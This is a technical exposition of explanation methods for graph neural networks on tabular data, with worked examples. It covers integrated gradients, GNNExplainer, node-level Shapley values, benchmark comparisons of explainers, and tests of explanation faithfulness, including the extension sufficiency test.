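Integrated gradients deal with flat regions by averaging the gradient over a straight path from a baseline b to the actual input x:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ( b + α(x − b) ) dα

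The software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the path. For the capped score, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each neighbour gets 0.5. For 2·x₁ + x₁·x₂, the attributions are 2.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. In both cases, the attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output, as the method guarantees for any reasonably smooth network.

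The integrated gradients also equal the Shapley values here, but they don't always. For the function x₁·x₂² with both inputs at 1, they are 0.33 and 0.67, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each.

On a feature graph, each column needs its own baseline, such as its average. The path from the baseline to the actual record may pass through impossible records. For example, if smoking is coded as 0 or 1, the network receives a value of 0.5 halfway between a non-smoker and a smoker. On a row graph, the values of all rows within reach move along the path together, giving a score for each column of each row.

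### GNNExplainer's learned masks

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, search for a small part of the graph, G_S, and a small set of features, X_S, that are enough for the network to make the same prediction. They express this as maximising the mutual information

MI = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S, X = X_S)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about the predicted class Y. The first term is fixed because the network is already trained, so the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty about Y.

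Twenty edges already form about a million subgraphs, so the method doesn't try them one by one. It gives each edge e a mask value ω_e between 0 and 1, multiplies the edge by it, and adjusts all the masks by gradient descent while the network's own weights stay fixed. In the form that He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, give for current software, the quantity to minimise is

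−log P(ŷ | masked graph) + α · Σ ω_e + β · H(ω)

The first term keeps the original prediction ŷ probable. The second adds a penalty α for every edge that remains, and the third pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. The edges with the highest mask values form the explanation.

The penalty α can decide what the user sees. If borrower r's score of 0.5 is treated as log-odds, the probability is 0.62. Without the third term, the best solution keeps both edges in full when α = 0.05 and drops both when α = 0.13. When α = 0.11, the two masks should add up to about 0.96, and any split is equally good. Adding the third term then favours keeping one edge and dropping the other. Borrowers s and t have the same income and weight, so only the random starting values determine which of them the explanation names.

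Features get a mask too. Multiplying a value by its mask would have no effect on r's income, which is already zero. Ying and colleagues therefore replace masked values with random draws from the data:

X = Z + (X_S − Z) · F

Z is the random draw and F is the mask. The network receives the real value when F = 1 and the random one when F = 0. Drawing 0.8 for r's income would raise the score by 0.4, which shows that the network uses this feature.

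In the original method, all nodes share one feature mask F, with one entry per column. If a prediction depends on the income of s and the age of t, the feature mask highlights income and age, and the edge mask highlights s and t, but neither shows which feature matters for which node. On a feature graph, where each node holds a single number, a shared mask would have only one entry for the whole record. Both kinds of graph therefore need a separate mask entry for each value at each node.

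The explanation for a prediction about one row tends to be a small connected piece of the graph around that row. In a feature graph, the explanation can consist of several disconnected pieces, because the readout collects information from all nodes.

### What the masks leave out

*Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) points out that a mask between 0 and 1 has no sign, so it does not show whether a feature or edge made the prediction more or less likely. He, Rafiey and colleagues found that GNNExplainer also drops the evidence against a prediction. The optimisation moves an edge's mask towards 1 if raising it always makes the predicted class more probable. If raising it always makes the class less probable, the mask goes to 0, as it does for irrelevant edges.

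They tested this on artificial graphs of 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 blue and the rest grey. A one-layer linear network learned to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's masks were almost identical to those produced by a simple rule that gives 1 to every edge with a positive gradient and 0 to the others, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. For a node with three red neighbours and two blue ones, the explanation would show only the three red ones, so a reader could not tell from it that the decision was close.

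In two-class problems, a simple remedy is to run the method again with the opposite class as the target. Subtracting the second set of masks from the first gave a result with a similarity of 0.974 to the signed gradients. For a loan refusal, the second run would highlight the neighbours that counted towards approval.

The theory requires the gradient of an edge to keep its sign as the mask moves from 1 to 0. He, Rafiey and colleagues found that, on real data, most edges met this condition when the network classified nodes, as in a row graph. When it classified whole graphs, as in a feature graph, the gradients of almost all edges changed sign. The masks often still resembled the simple rule, but there is less reason to rely on the resemblance.

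### Shapley values over nodes

Shapley values can also be computed with the nodes of a graph as the players. For a set of nodes T, Muschalik and colleagues define v(T) as the network's output when the nodes in T keep their values, all other nodes take baseline values, and the edges stay in place. On a row graph, this gives one number per row, which shows which rows mattered but not which of their columns. On a feature graph, it gives one number per column, which is the usual feature attribution.

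Muschalik and colleagues propose using the average of each node feature over the whole graph as the baseline. This suits molecules and row graphs, where all nodes have the same kinds of values. On a feature graph, it would average a patient's age with their blood pressure, so the baseline for each column should instead be that column's average over the training rows.

The same framework can report joint effects separately. The Möbius interaction of a group S is the part of the output that arises only when all its members are present:

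m(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

For the function 2·x₁ + x₁·x₂, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the interactions are 2 for x₁ alone, 0 for x₂ alone and 1 for the pair. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved, which gives 2.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. A user who sees all three interactions also learns that x₂ matters only in combination with x₁.

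### GraphSHAP-IQ and its limits

Computing exact interactions and Shapley values for n nodes normally takes 2ⁿ runs of the network. GraphSHAP-IQ, an algorithm by Muschalik and colleagues, needs far fewer when the graph is sparse. After L layers, a node's representation depends only on nodes up to L steps away, so it cannot include joint effects involving nodes outside that range. If the readout and output are linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of the node representations, which adds no new joint effects, so any group of nodes that does not fit within a single node's range has an interaction of exactly zero. The algorithm runs the network only for the remaining groups, calculates their interactions, and adds up each node's shares to get its Shapley value.

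For a feature graph in which 30 columns form a chain, the number of runs is:

| Graph | Layers | Columns in range of a node | Runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | up to 3 | 116 |
| Chain | 2 | up to 5 | 432 |
| Chain | 6 | up to 13 | 77,824 |
| Every column linked to every other | 1 or more | 30 | 1,073,741,824 |

Muschalik and colleagues explained the prediction for a molecule of 30 atoms with 7,693 runs of the model. On BZR, a set of molecules with about 36 atoms each, their algorithm reduced the number of runs by a factor of about 10⁸ for one-layer networks, 10⁶ for two layers and 10⁴ for three.

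The same reasoning applies to IGNNet's log-odds, which are a sum with one term per node. On Bank 32 nh, where only three edges connect the 32 nodes, exact Shapley values would take at most 44 runs per record instead of 4.3 billion. But on Indian Pines, a node has 185 neighbours on average, and even a single layer would take more than 2¹⁸⁵ runs.

Most other feature graphs lose the saving as well. FiGNN, T2G-Former and INCE start by connecting every pair of columns, so every node can receive information from all the columns after one layer. A readout with hidden layers removes the guarantee even on a sparse graph. Muschalik and colleagues trained two versions of a two-layer network, and the one with a non-linear readout had joint effects between atoms too far apart to exchange messages.

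In a row graph, the prediction for one row depends only on rows within as many hops as the model has layers, so all other rows have a Shapley value of zero. Computing exact Shapley values takes one model run for every subset of the remaining rows, which are called players. With five neighbours per row, a one-layer model has six players and needs 64 runs, but a two-layer model can have 31 players and need about two billion. Measuring the effect of a single value, such as one neighbour's income, requires treating every value as a player. With 20 columns, even the one-layer model then has 120 players, so the Shapley values must be estimated by sampling.

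### A comparison of eight explainers

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer mostly on artificial graphs with planted shapes, such as rings, that determined the labels. It found the planted edges 17.1% more accurately on average than gradients and attention weights. But a network may rely on something other than the planted shape, so a faithful explanation can fail this test. They also argued that gradients were unsuitable for graphs because an edge is either present or absent.

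In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with the model's own behaviour. They used five datasets, including ones on citations, software developers and films, each with one task about nodes and one about edges. For each task, they trained two types of two-layer network and explained 100 predictions with each of eight methods.

Their main measure, pertinence, involves changing the input step by step, starting with the items that the explanation ranks highest. For edges, each step deletes one. For features, each step replaces a value with that of a typical case from another class. The same procedure in random order provides the comparison:

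pertinence = (1/K) · Σₖ [ 1 if C(k) < C_rand(k), otherwise 0 ]

C(k) is the model's output for the original prediction after k changes in the explanation's order, C_rand(k) is the output after k changes in random order, and K is the number of changes needed to flip the prediction, up to 100. K is also the second measure, called effective compactness, and lower values are better.

These are the averages for predictions about nodes, the task closest to a row graph:

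| Method | Features: pertinence | Features: changes to flip | Edges: pertinence | Edges: changes to flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.94 | 25.1 | 0.86 | 38.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 25.5 | 0.87 | 37.0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 32.2 | 0.54 | 42.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.87 | 35.9 | 0.75 | 43.1 |
| Gradient alone | 0.61 | 50.3 | 0.68 | 42.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 66.8 | 0.84 | 39.6 |
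| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 67.9 | 0.84 | 39.6 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 82.6 | 0.43 | 61.4 |

Gradient times input matches or beats every method in the table that was designed for graphs, and only the gradient alone is simpler. It took about 0.01 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.87 for GNNExplainer. Integrated gradients were hardly better and took about a hundred times as long in most tasks.

GNNExplainer scored higher on features than on edges in two of three tasks, with 0.67 against 0.48 for node regression and 0.76 against 0.54 for edge classification. For edge regression, both scores were 0.60. Nerini and colleagues suggest that methods such as GNNExplainer suffer because they have no access to the inside of the model and rely on random perturbations. This is not quite right, since GNNExplainer adjusts its masks using the model's gradients. The results of He, Rafiey and colleagues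 offer a better explanation. If the masks mostly reflect the sign of an edge's gradient and ignore its size, many edges get similar masks, and their order is close to random. It is less clear why the feature masks avoid this problem.

An explanation with a pertinence near 0.5 may still be useful, because the measure counts ties as failures. For example, if the output falls to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in the explanation's order and to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 in random order, the pertinence is only 0.33, even though the explanation's order does at least as well at every step. GNNExplainer also needs about as many edge deletions to flip a prediction as the best methods do.

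The comparison has larger gaps for tables. It includes no feature graphs or Shapley methods, and most of its graphs have links that exist independently of the features. The software is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily rerun it on their own graphs. Nerini and colleagues advise measuring pertinence again on new data, with at least 200 cases, before deploying a model. Gradient times input is still a sensible first choice for a row graph because it is fast and produces the same result every time.

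### Neighbouring rows as an explanation

A short list of influential rows is easier to read than a large table of scores, but it may leave out too much. *Designing Graph Neural Networks in Compliance with the European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies GNNExplainer to a two-layer network that rates customers' creditworthiness. A picture of the direct neighbours is easy to understand, but the paper questions whether it captures enough of the decision. Because the network has two layers, it omits part of the network's input. Wider pictures quickly become complicated.

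Many row-graph networks receive only the features of neighbouring rows, although people also tend to assume that neighbours matter because of what happened to them. Nerini and colleagues give an example of a loan explanation that mentions the applicant's links to three accounts with earlier defaults, which is faithful only if the network receives past defaults as an input. In networks that receive only features, the neighbours' outcomes may have influenced the weights during training, but changing them afterwards has no effect on the prediction. Borrower r's score is 0.5 whether or not s and t repaid their loans, so telling r that "similar borrowers defaulted" would be plausible but wrong about the model.

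All the methods so far keep the edges fixed, even though the edges may depend on the features, as in the GNAN example with the loan amount. If r's income rises from 0 to 1 and the edges stay the same, the score rises from 0.5 to 1. But if the new income makes the rule replace neighbors s and t with two borrowers whose incomes are 0.6, the score rises only to 0.8. To find the effect of a raise on r's score, the analyst has to rebuild the graph and run the network again.

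### Summaries of the neighbourhood

It is also possible to avoid explaining a graph network at all. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz (2026), in *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs*, calculate summaries of each node's neighbourhood in advance, add them to the table as new columns, and train an ordinary model on the result. Starting from the node's own features, each step applies a fixed function r, such as the mean, sum, maximum or minimum, to the neighbours' values from the step before:

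h_v⁽ᵏ⁾ = r( { h_u⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ : u is a neighbour of v } )

With 20 original columns, four functions and two steps, the new table has 20 × (1 + 4 × 2) = 180 columns. A plain neural network trained on such tables rivalled or beat well-tuned graph networks on 12 of 14 standard benchmarks, often using the mean alone. On Roman Empire, its best version reached 80.3% accuracy, well below the 91.1% of a graph convolutional network.

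The usual tools for tables can then explain the model. In the income example, the columns would be "own income" (0) and "neighbours' mean income" (1). If the model weights them equally, their attributions are 0 and 0.5, so the user can see that the score comes from the neighbours. On Minesweeper, a benchmark based on the computer game, Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz used SHAP values to find that the most important column was the share of neighbouring cells with no bombs around them. This revealed a rule that a person can check, namely that a cell cannot contain a bomb if that share is above zero.

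This clarity is harder to achieve with the hybrid models that lenders might otherwise use. In *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction*, Yang and Vasistha (2026) turned the Home Credit tables into a graph of 31 million nodes and got their best results by adding a graph network's customer representations to the ordinary columns. A loan officer can understand an attribution for "neighbours' mean income" but not one for the seventeenth number in such a representation.

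The summaries discard the identity of the neighbours. A mean income of 0.5 could come from two neighbours with 0.5 each or from one with 0 and one with 1, and a model that receives only the mean gets the same input in both cases. If the graph links similar rows, a row's own income will also be strongly correlated with its neighbours' incomes, so how a Shapley explanation divides credit between them can depend heavily on the type of Shapley value. The column labels can also mislead. In the five-borrower graph with edges 1–4, 2–4 and 3–5, rows 3 and 5 are each other's only neighbours, so the "two-step mean" for row 3 is its own value. Excluding the row itself when computing the summaries avoids this.

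The explanation also describes only the new model. If a hospital already uses a graph network, an equally accurate model trained on summaries may reach its predictions differently from that network.

### Blood counts and sepsis

*Edges are all you need* (Walke, Steinbach and colleagues, 2025) shows how much explanations can differ between models trained on the same patients. The models predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from age, sex and five blood values. The data came from patients on ordinary wards in Leipzig, with a separate test set from a hospital in Greifswald. One row graph linked each blood count to its nearest neighbours, and another linked it to nodes for intervals of each blood value. Graph networks trained on these reached an AUC of up to 0.875, about the same as tree ensembles and a plain neural network.

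Walke and colleagues used partial dependence to explain all the models in the same way. This method sets one feature to a series of values and records the model's average prediction at each. A rising curve means that higher values make the model predict sepsis more often, and the variance of the curve is used to measure the feature's importance. The direction and importance of the features' effects differed greatly between models, so a doctor should not treat any one curve as a fact about sepsis. Grouping the models by feature importance put the tree-based models in one group and the graph networks, logistic regression and the plain neural network in the other, so the type of model apparently mattered more than whether it used a graph.

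On a row graph, partial dependence also requires deciding whether to change the neighbours' values too. For borrower r, raising only r's income from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the score, while raising everyone's income adds 1. The first curve describes the effect of the borrower's own income, and the second combines it with the effect of the neighbours' incomes.

Walke and colleagues obtained a much higher AUC, up to 0.957, when they linked repeated blood counts of the same patient over time. These links add information that a single row does not contain. Of the three versions they built, only one restricts each blood count to information from earlier ones. The other two let later measurements influence the prediction, so they could help label old records but not warn a doctor in time. An explanation that lists the influential blood counts with their dates would show that the model used later measurements,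 but a ranking of the seven features would not.

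## Testing an explanation for faithfulness

The sepsis models ranked the same features so differently that agreement between models does not show whether an explanation is right about any one of them. Testing an explanation requires changing the model's input and observing how the prediction changes. If an explanation ranks income first, changing income should move the prediction more than changing a low-ranked column.

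Some researchers test faithfulness by checking whether an explanation's scores add up to the model's prediction. Sarpong and Commey note that methods whose scores add up by construction pass this test trivially. IGNNet is one such method.

### The procedure

The same four steps work for feature scores, edges and neighbouring rows:

1. Select the highest-scoring items as the explanation.
2. Choose the values that will replace the items to be changed.
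3. Run the model with everything except the explanation replaced, which tests sufficiency, and then with only the explanation replaced, which tests necessity.
4. Repeat the third step with random sets of the same size.

| Explanation | What to change | Possible replacement | Source of the random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | A column's input value | Values of that column in training rows | All columns |
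| Edges | The message along an edge | The average message, or none | Edges that can affect the prediction |
| Neighbouring rows | All of a row's feature values | The values of another training row | Rows that can affect the prediction |

Where the random sets are drawn from matters most in a row graph. With 5,000 patients, a randomly chosen patient is usually too far away in the graph to affect the prediction, so even a poor explanation would beat a random one.

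The 65-year-old smoker from the IGNNet example shows how the test works. The predicted risk is 0.63, and the replacement values come from the 50-year-old non-smoker used as the baseline before. Each row treats one feature as the whole explanation:

| Explanation | Node score | Risk if only this feature is kept | Fall | Risk if only this feature is replaced | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.29 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
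| Blood pressure | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Smoking | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Average (a random choice) | | | 0.35 | | 0.18 |

If an explanation is good, the model's output falls only a little when just the features it picks are kept, and falls a lot when those features are replaced. The raw node scores rank age first, but age does worse than a random choice on both measures. Smoking does better on both. Unlike the comparison with KernelSHAP, this test doesn't need a second explanation as a reference.

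### Common scores

*BAGEL*, a benchmark for explanations of graph networks, uses the two falls in the table as its measures. With p as the probability of the class the model originally predicted, *BAGEL* (2022) defines them as

sufficiency = p(whole input) − p(explanation only)

comprehensiveness = p(whole input) − p(everything but the explanation)

Lower values of the first measure are better, despite its name. For explanations made up of graded scores, the benchmark averages the measures over several cut-offs, so that the result does not depend on a single choice of how many items count as the explanation.

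Other scores use the predicted class instead of its probability. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, write the usual pair as

Fid⁺ = | 1[ŷ = y] − 1[ŷ_C = y] |

Fid⁻ = | 1[ŷ = y] − 1[ŷ_E = y] |

Here y is the true class, ŷ is the prediction for the whole input, ŷ_E is the prediction from the explanation alone and ŷ_C is the prediction from the rest of the input. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A high Fid⁺ means the explanation is necessary, and a low Fid⁻ means it is sufficient. If the smoker's true class is high-risk and the cut-off is 0.5, Fid⁺ and Fid⁻ are both 1 for smoking, so smoking is necessary but not sufficient.

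A test of faithfulness should not use the true class. Suppose a model wrongly predicts class B for a case of class A, and predicts C once the explanation is removed. The explanation clearly mattered, but both brackets are 0, so Fid⁺ is also 0. Comparing the new prediction with the model's original one avoids this problem.

Christiansen and colleagues also use a smoother measure, unfaithfulness:

Unf = 1 − exp( −KL( p(Y | whole input) ‖ p(Y | explanation only) ) )

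KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·ln(p/q), which is zero when the class probabilities p and q are equal. For the smoker, unfaithfulness is 0.075 for smoking, 0.34 for age and 0.37 for blood pressure. Like Fid⁻, unfaithfulness measures only sufficiency.

These scores judge a set of items and ignore the numbers attached to them. For feature scores φ, the faithfulness correlation uses the numbers too. In the form given in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), it is

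corr_S( f(x) − f(x with the features in S replaced), Σ_{j in S} φⱼ )

where S runs over random groups of features of a fixed size. With groups of one, replacing age, blood pressure and smoking lowers the smoker's log-odds by 0.44, 0.36 and 1.53. The correlation of these drops with the raw node scores is −0.91. Subtracting the baseline scores raises it to 0.98, and the Shapley values reach 1.00. Like cosine similarity, a correlation ignores the overall size of the scores, so the tester should compare that too.

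*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that explanations can be highly faithful by one metric and unfaithful by another. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore means little unless the metric and replacement values are given.

### Random explanations of equal size

Christiansen and colleagues tested graph networks that explain themselves by pointing to part of the input, and compared each explanation with random parts of the same size. In this selection from their results, the first figure in each pair is for the model's explanation and the second for the random one:

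| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) | Fid⁻ (lower is better) | Fid⁺ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN+P, drug molecules | 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.33 / 0.22 |
| GISST, drug molecules | 0.87 | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| ProtGNN, mutagens | 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.20 |
| PIGNN+P, artificial shapes | 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.01 / 0.50 |

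ProtGNN gets a perfect unfaithfulness score of zero on the mutagens, but so do random explanations. PIGNN+P classifies every artificial graph correctly, but its explanations of those graphs do worse than random ones on all three measures. The same design does well on the drug molecules, so good results on one dataset don't guarantee good results on another. The mutagen figures are rough because that dataset has only 188 graphs, with about 19 in each test set.

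Christiansen and colleagues suggest that the explanations may be faithful to the models' internal concepts but stop being faithful when the software translates them into nodes and edges. IGNNet's scores have a similar weakness when users interpret its nodes as table columns.

An explanation can fail to beat a random choice without being wrong. If a borrower's score depends equally on two neighbours, an explanation that names one of them cannot do better than a random pick. The test is informative only when some items matter more than others.

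### Redundant features

Suppose a model predicts 1 whenever x₁ or x₂ is true, and both are true for the record in question. Replacement sets a feature to false:

| Explanation | Prediction if only the explanation is kept | Prediction if only the explanation is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 |

x₁ alone is sufficient but not necessary, like "high income" for the bank that also accepts large collateral. With the rule "x₁ and x₂", x₁ would be necessary but not sufficient.

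Many self-explaining networks are trained to give this kind of incomplete explanation. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues define a minimal explanation as the smallest part of the input from which the model still makes the same prediction. They study several popular designs, assuming perfect accuracy and that each part of the input is either fully included in the explanation or left out. They prove that training these designs reaches its optimum exactly when the network outputs minimal explanations. For the rule above, x₁ alone and x₂ alone are both minimal explanations, and the training objective doesn't determine which one the user sees.

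Their definition of faithfulness combines two quantities:

Suf = exp( −E[Δ] ), with changes outside the explanation

Nec = 1 − exp( −E[Δ] ), with changes inside it

Δ is 1 if a change alters the prediction and 0 otherwise, and E[Δ] is its average over the changes tried. The degree of faithfulness is the harmonic mean of Suf and Nec, so it is zero whenever either is zero. For x₁ alone, Suf is 1 and Nec is 0, so this minimal explanation has zero faithfulness, like the single edge of a triangle in the first section.

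For both features together, three changes are possible: making x₁ false, x₂ false, or both false. Only the last alters the prediction, so Nec is 1 − e^(−1/3) = 0.28 and faithfulness is 0.44. Even if every change altered the prediction, Nec would reach only 0.63, while Suf never falls below 0.37. Because the two have different ranges, it is clearer to report the average changes themselves.

Azzolin and colleagues also prove that Nec is above zero only if the explanation overlaps with every prime implicant. A prime implicant is a minimal set of input parts that guarantees the prediction whatever other parts are present. The rule "x₁ or x₂" has two prime implicants, x₁ and x₂, so only an explanation that contains both can have a Nec above zero.

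Minimal explanations can also fail to distinguish one model from another. For example, one classifier tests whether a graph has at least one edge, and another tests whether every node has an edge. Both return yes for a triangle, and any single edge is a minimal explanation for both. Their prime implicants differ, because the second classifier needs two edges, since one edge leaves the third node isolated.

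Real tables often contain near-duplicate columns, such as a customer's call minutes and the charge for those calls. Suppose two such columns are both 1 for a customer and 0 for a typical one. Three models that make the same prediction for this customer respond differently to changes:

| Model | Fall if x₁ is replaced | Fall if x₂ is replaced | Fall if both are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses x₁ only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
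| Averages the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁ or x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A tester who changes one column at a time would wrongly conclude that the third model uses neither column. To avoid this, the tester can group columns that are almost copies of each other in the training data, change each group as a whole, and then change its columns separately. The group result shows whether the information matters to the model, and the separate results show which column the model takes it from. If only the joint change has an effect, the accurate explanation is that either column is enough.

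### Values for the changed columns

A graph network needs a value at every node, so a tester who removes a column from a feature graph must put another value in its place. *TabSHAP* (2026) needs no replacement because it works with models that receive a record as text. It deletes features from the text one at a time and compares its own order of deletion with a random one.

Zero is a poor substitute for a feature's real value. IGNNet scales each column so that zero is the lowest training value, so setting age to zero turns the 65-year-old smoker into a 20-year-old. Setting both smoking columns to zero creates a patient recorded as neither a smoker nor a non-smoker. Deleting the node instead gives the network a smaller graph than any it was trained on, and the node's neighbours no longer receive the message it sent during training.

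The prediction may then change because the input is unusual rather than because it lacks information. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) argues that this problem undermines Fid⁺ and Fid⁻. It proposes removing a random selection of edges, which keeps more of the changed graphs close to the originals but helps only when the model uses the edges.

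Fixed replacement values also bias the result. *GInX-Eval* (2023) reports the criticism that removal favours items far from the baseline. For example, suppose a model is f = 5·x₁ + x₂, with both columns measured in standard deviations from their averages, and a record has x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2. Replacing x₁ with its average changes the output by 0.5, and replacing x₂ changes it by 2, so x₂ seems more important. Drawing random replacements from each column instead gives an average absolute change of about 4.0 for x₁ and 2.0 for x₂, assuming normal distributions.

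Both results are right. Substituting averages shows which feature makes this record's prediction differ from an average record's, while substituting random values shows how strongly the prediction depends on each feature. A test should use the same comparison as the explanation. Shapley values computed against an average record would rank x₂ first, and a test with random values would wrongly judge that ranking unfaithful.

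Using observed values as replacements also causes problems. Drawing each column separately can create impossible records, as it does for marginal Shapley values. Taking all the replacement values from a single training row keeps them consistent with one another, but not with the values that stay. Using only rows that resemble the record in the columns that stay produces more realistic records, but the test then measures how much information a column adds to the others, not whether the model uses it. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are near-duplicates and x₂ stays, every suitable row has almost the same x₁, so replacing x₁ hardly changes the prediction, even in a model that uses x₁ alone.

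*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) concludes that no single treatment of missing values captures a model's behaviour, and therefore evaluates explanations under several. For tables, it is reasonable to test with both a fixed reference record and values from random training rows. If the results differ, the tester should check whether the changed records are much further from the training data than real test rows.

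Tests designed for other graphs may also need adapting. In *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) replace some nodes' features with those of random nodes in the dataset. If the predicted class stays the same, they check whether the explanation does too. This suits a row graph, but on a feature graph it could put a blood pressure value into the age node, so each replacement value must come from the same column.

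### Accurate models with unrelated explanations

Some self-explaining graph networks consist of an extractor, which selects a small part of the graph, and a classifier, which makes the prediction. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that the selected part need not contain the reason for the prediction, even though the classifier receives only that part.

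Their main example is the task of deciding whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the answer. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn that violet means yes and green means no. Every prediction is then correct, but each explanation is a node that appears in every graph and is unrelated to the number of red or blue nodes. The extractor works out the answer itself and uses the selected node only to pass that answer to the classifier.

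Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate and prove that five existing designs can reach the lowest possible expected loss with them. Most of these designs minimise prediction errors plus a penalty on the size of the explanation. The code minimises both because it produces no errors and its explanation is a single node, the smallest allowed. The proof shows only that training can end in such a solution. It assumes all-or-nothing selection and, for each class, at least one node that occurs in every graph, though an extended version relaxes the second condition.

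The usual tests can miss this failure. Take a graph with a red majority, explained by the green node:

- **Keep only the green node.** With no red or blue nodes left, blue is not in the majority, so the extractor selects green again. The explanation appears sufficient.
- **Remove the green node.** The classifier no longer receives the node it relies on, and its prediction becomes uncertain. The explanation appears necessary.
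- **Remove edges elsewhere.** The colour counts do not change, and neither does the prediction.
- **Swap the rest of the graph with that of another graph of the same class.** Red still has the majority, so the prediction again stays the same.

Tests of necessity are poorly suited to finding degenerate explanations, because the classifier does depend on the selected node. The explanation doesn't show why the extractor selected it. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies another check, which feeds an explanation back into the model to see whether it selects the same part again. This check would not expose the green node either.

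### The extension sufficiency test

Azzolin and colleagues propose a stricter test of sufficiency, EST:

EST(R, G) = max over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d( f(G), f(G′) )

R is the explanation, G is the whole graph and d measures the difference between two predictions. The test keeps the explanation, removes different combinations of the rest of the graph, and records the largest change in the prediction. For the green node, keeping two blue nodes and one red node is enough to reverse the prediction, which shows that the explanation is unfaithful.

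Trying every combination would take too long, so the software samples them. It keeps each node outside the explanation with probability one half, does the same for the remaining edges, and draws 50 such samples in the main experiments. In the idealised colour example, with 60 blue and 40 red nodes, a single sample removes the blue majority about 3% of the time, and at least one of 50 samples does so with probability 0.76. With 70 blue and 30 red nodes, the probability for 50 samples falls to 0.002. Sampling subsets of different sizes, including the explanation on its own, would make the test stronger with little extra computation.

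To obtain cases with a known answer, Azzolin and colleagues trained models to output explanations chosen in advance, some irrelevant to the task and some containing everything relevant. The table gives the percentage of explanations that each test rejected, averaged over three models:

| Test | Irrelevant: colours | Irrelevant: digits | Irrelevant: molecules | Irrelevant: texts | Relevant: colours | Relevant: digits |
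|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation (Fid⁻) | 19 | 82 | 50 | 36 | 1 | 8 |
| Remove the explanation (Fid⁺) | 21 | 50 | 5 | 24 | – | – |
| Remove edges outside it | 6 | 99 | 72 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Swap the rest of the graph | 2 | 99 | 99 | 11 | 82 | 65 |
| EST | 48 | 100 | 96 | 55 | 1 | 4 |

A good test has high figures in the first four columns and low figures in the last two. EST is the only test that never fails badly. Swapping the rest of the graph looks excellent on digits and molecules, but it also rejects most good explanations. EST misses about half of the irrelevant explanations on two datasets, so passing it does not prove that an explanation is faithful. For one model on the colour graphs, using more samples raised the rejection rate to about 65%.

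Degenerate explanations also appeared in ordinary training, with settings that favoured small explanations:

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the explanations contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, colours | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes, in the run examined |
| SMGNN, digits | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| GSAT, digits | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit and some background |
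| SMGNN, texts | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |
| GSAT, texts | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole text |

SMGNN gave useless explanations for digits and sensible ones for texts, so you can't tell from a model's design or accuracy whether its explanations can be trusted. The last row shows a flaw in EST, which accepts any explanation that includes everything because such an explanation is always sufficient. The test can also reject a faithful explanation if the model reacts to an unusual graph. Azzolin and colleagues accept this second error because they consider it less harmful than trusting a false explanation.

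### What carries over to tables

The proof about degenerate explanations applies to models that select part of the graph and predict from that part alone. Such a model could easily fail this way on a feature graph, because every record has a node for every column. The extractor could select the age node for low-risk patients and the blood-pressure node for high-risk ones, regardless of what actually determined the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues note that the failure also extends to predictions about single nodes, which are the kind made in a row graph.

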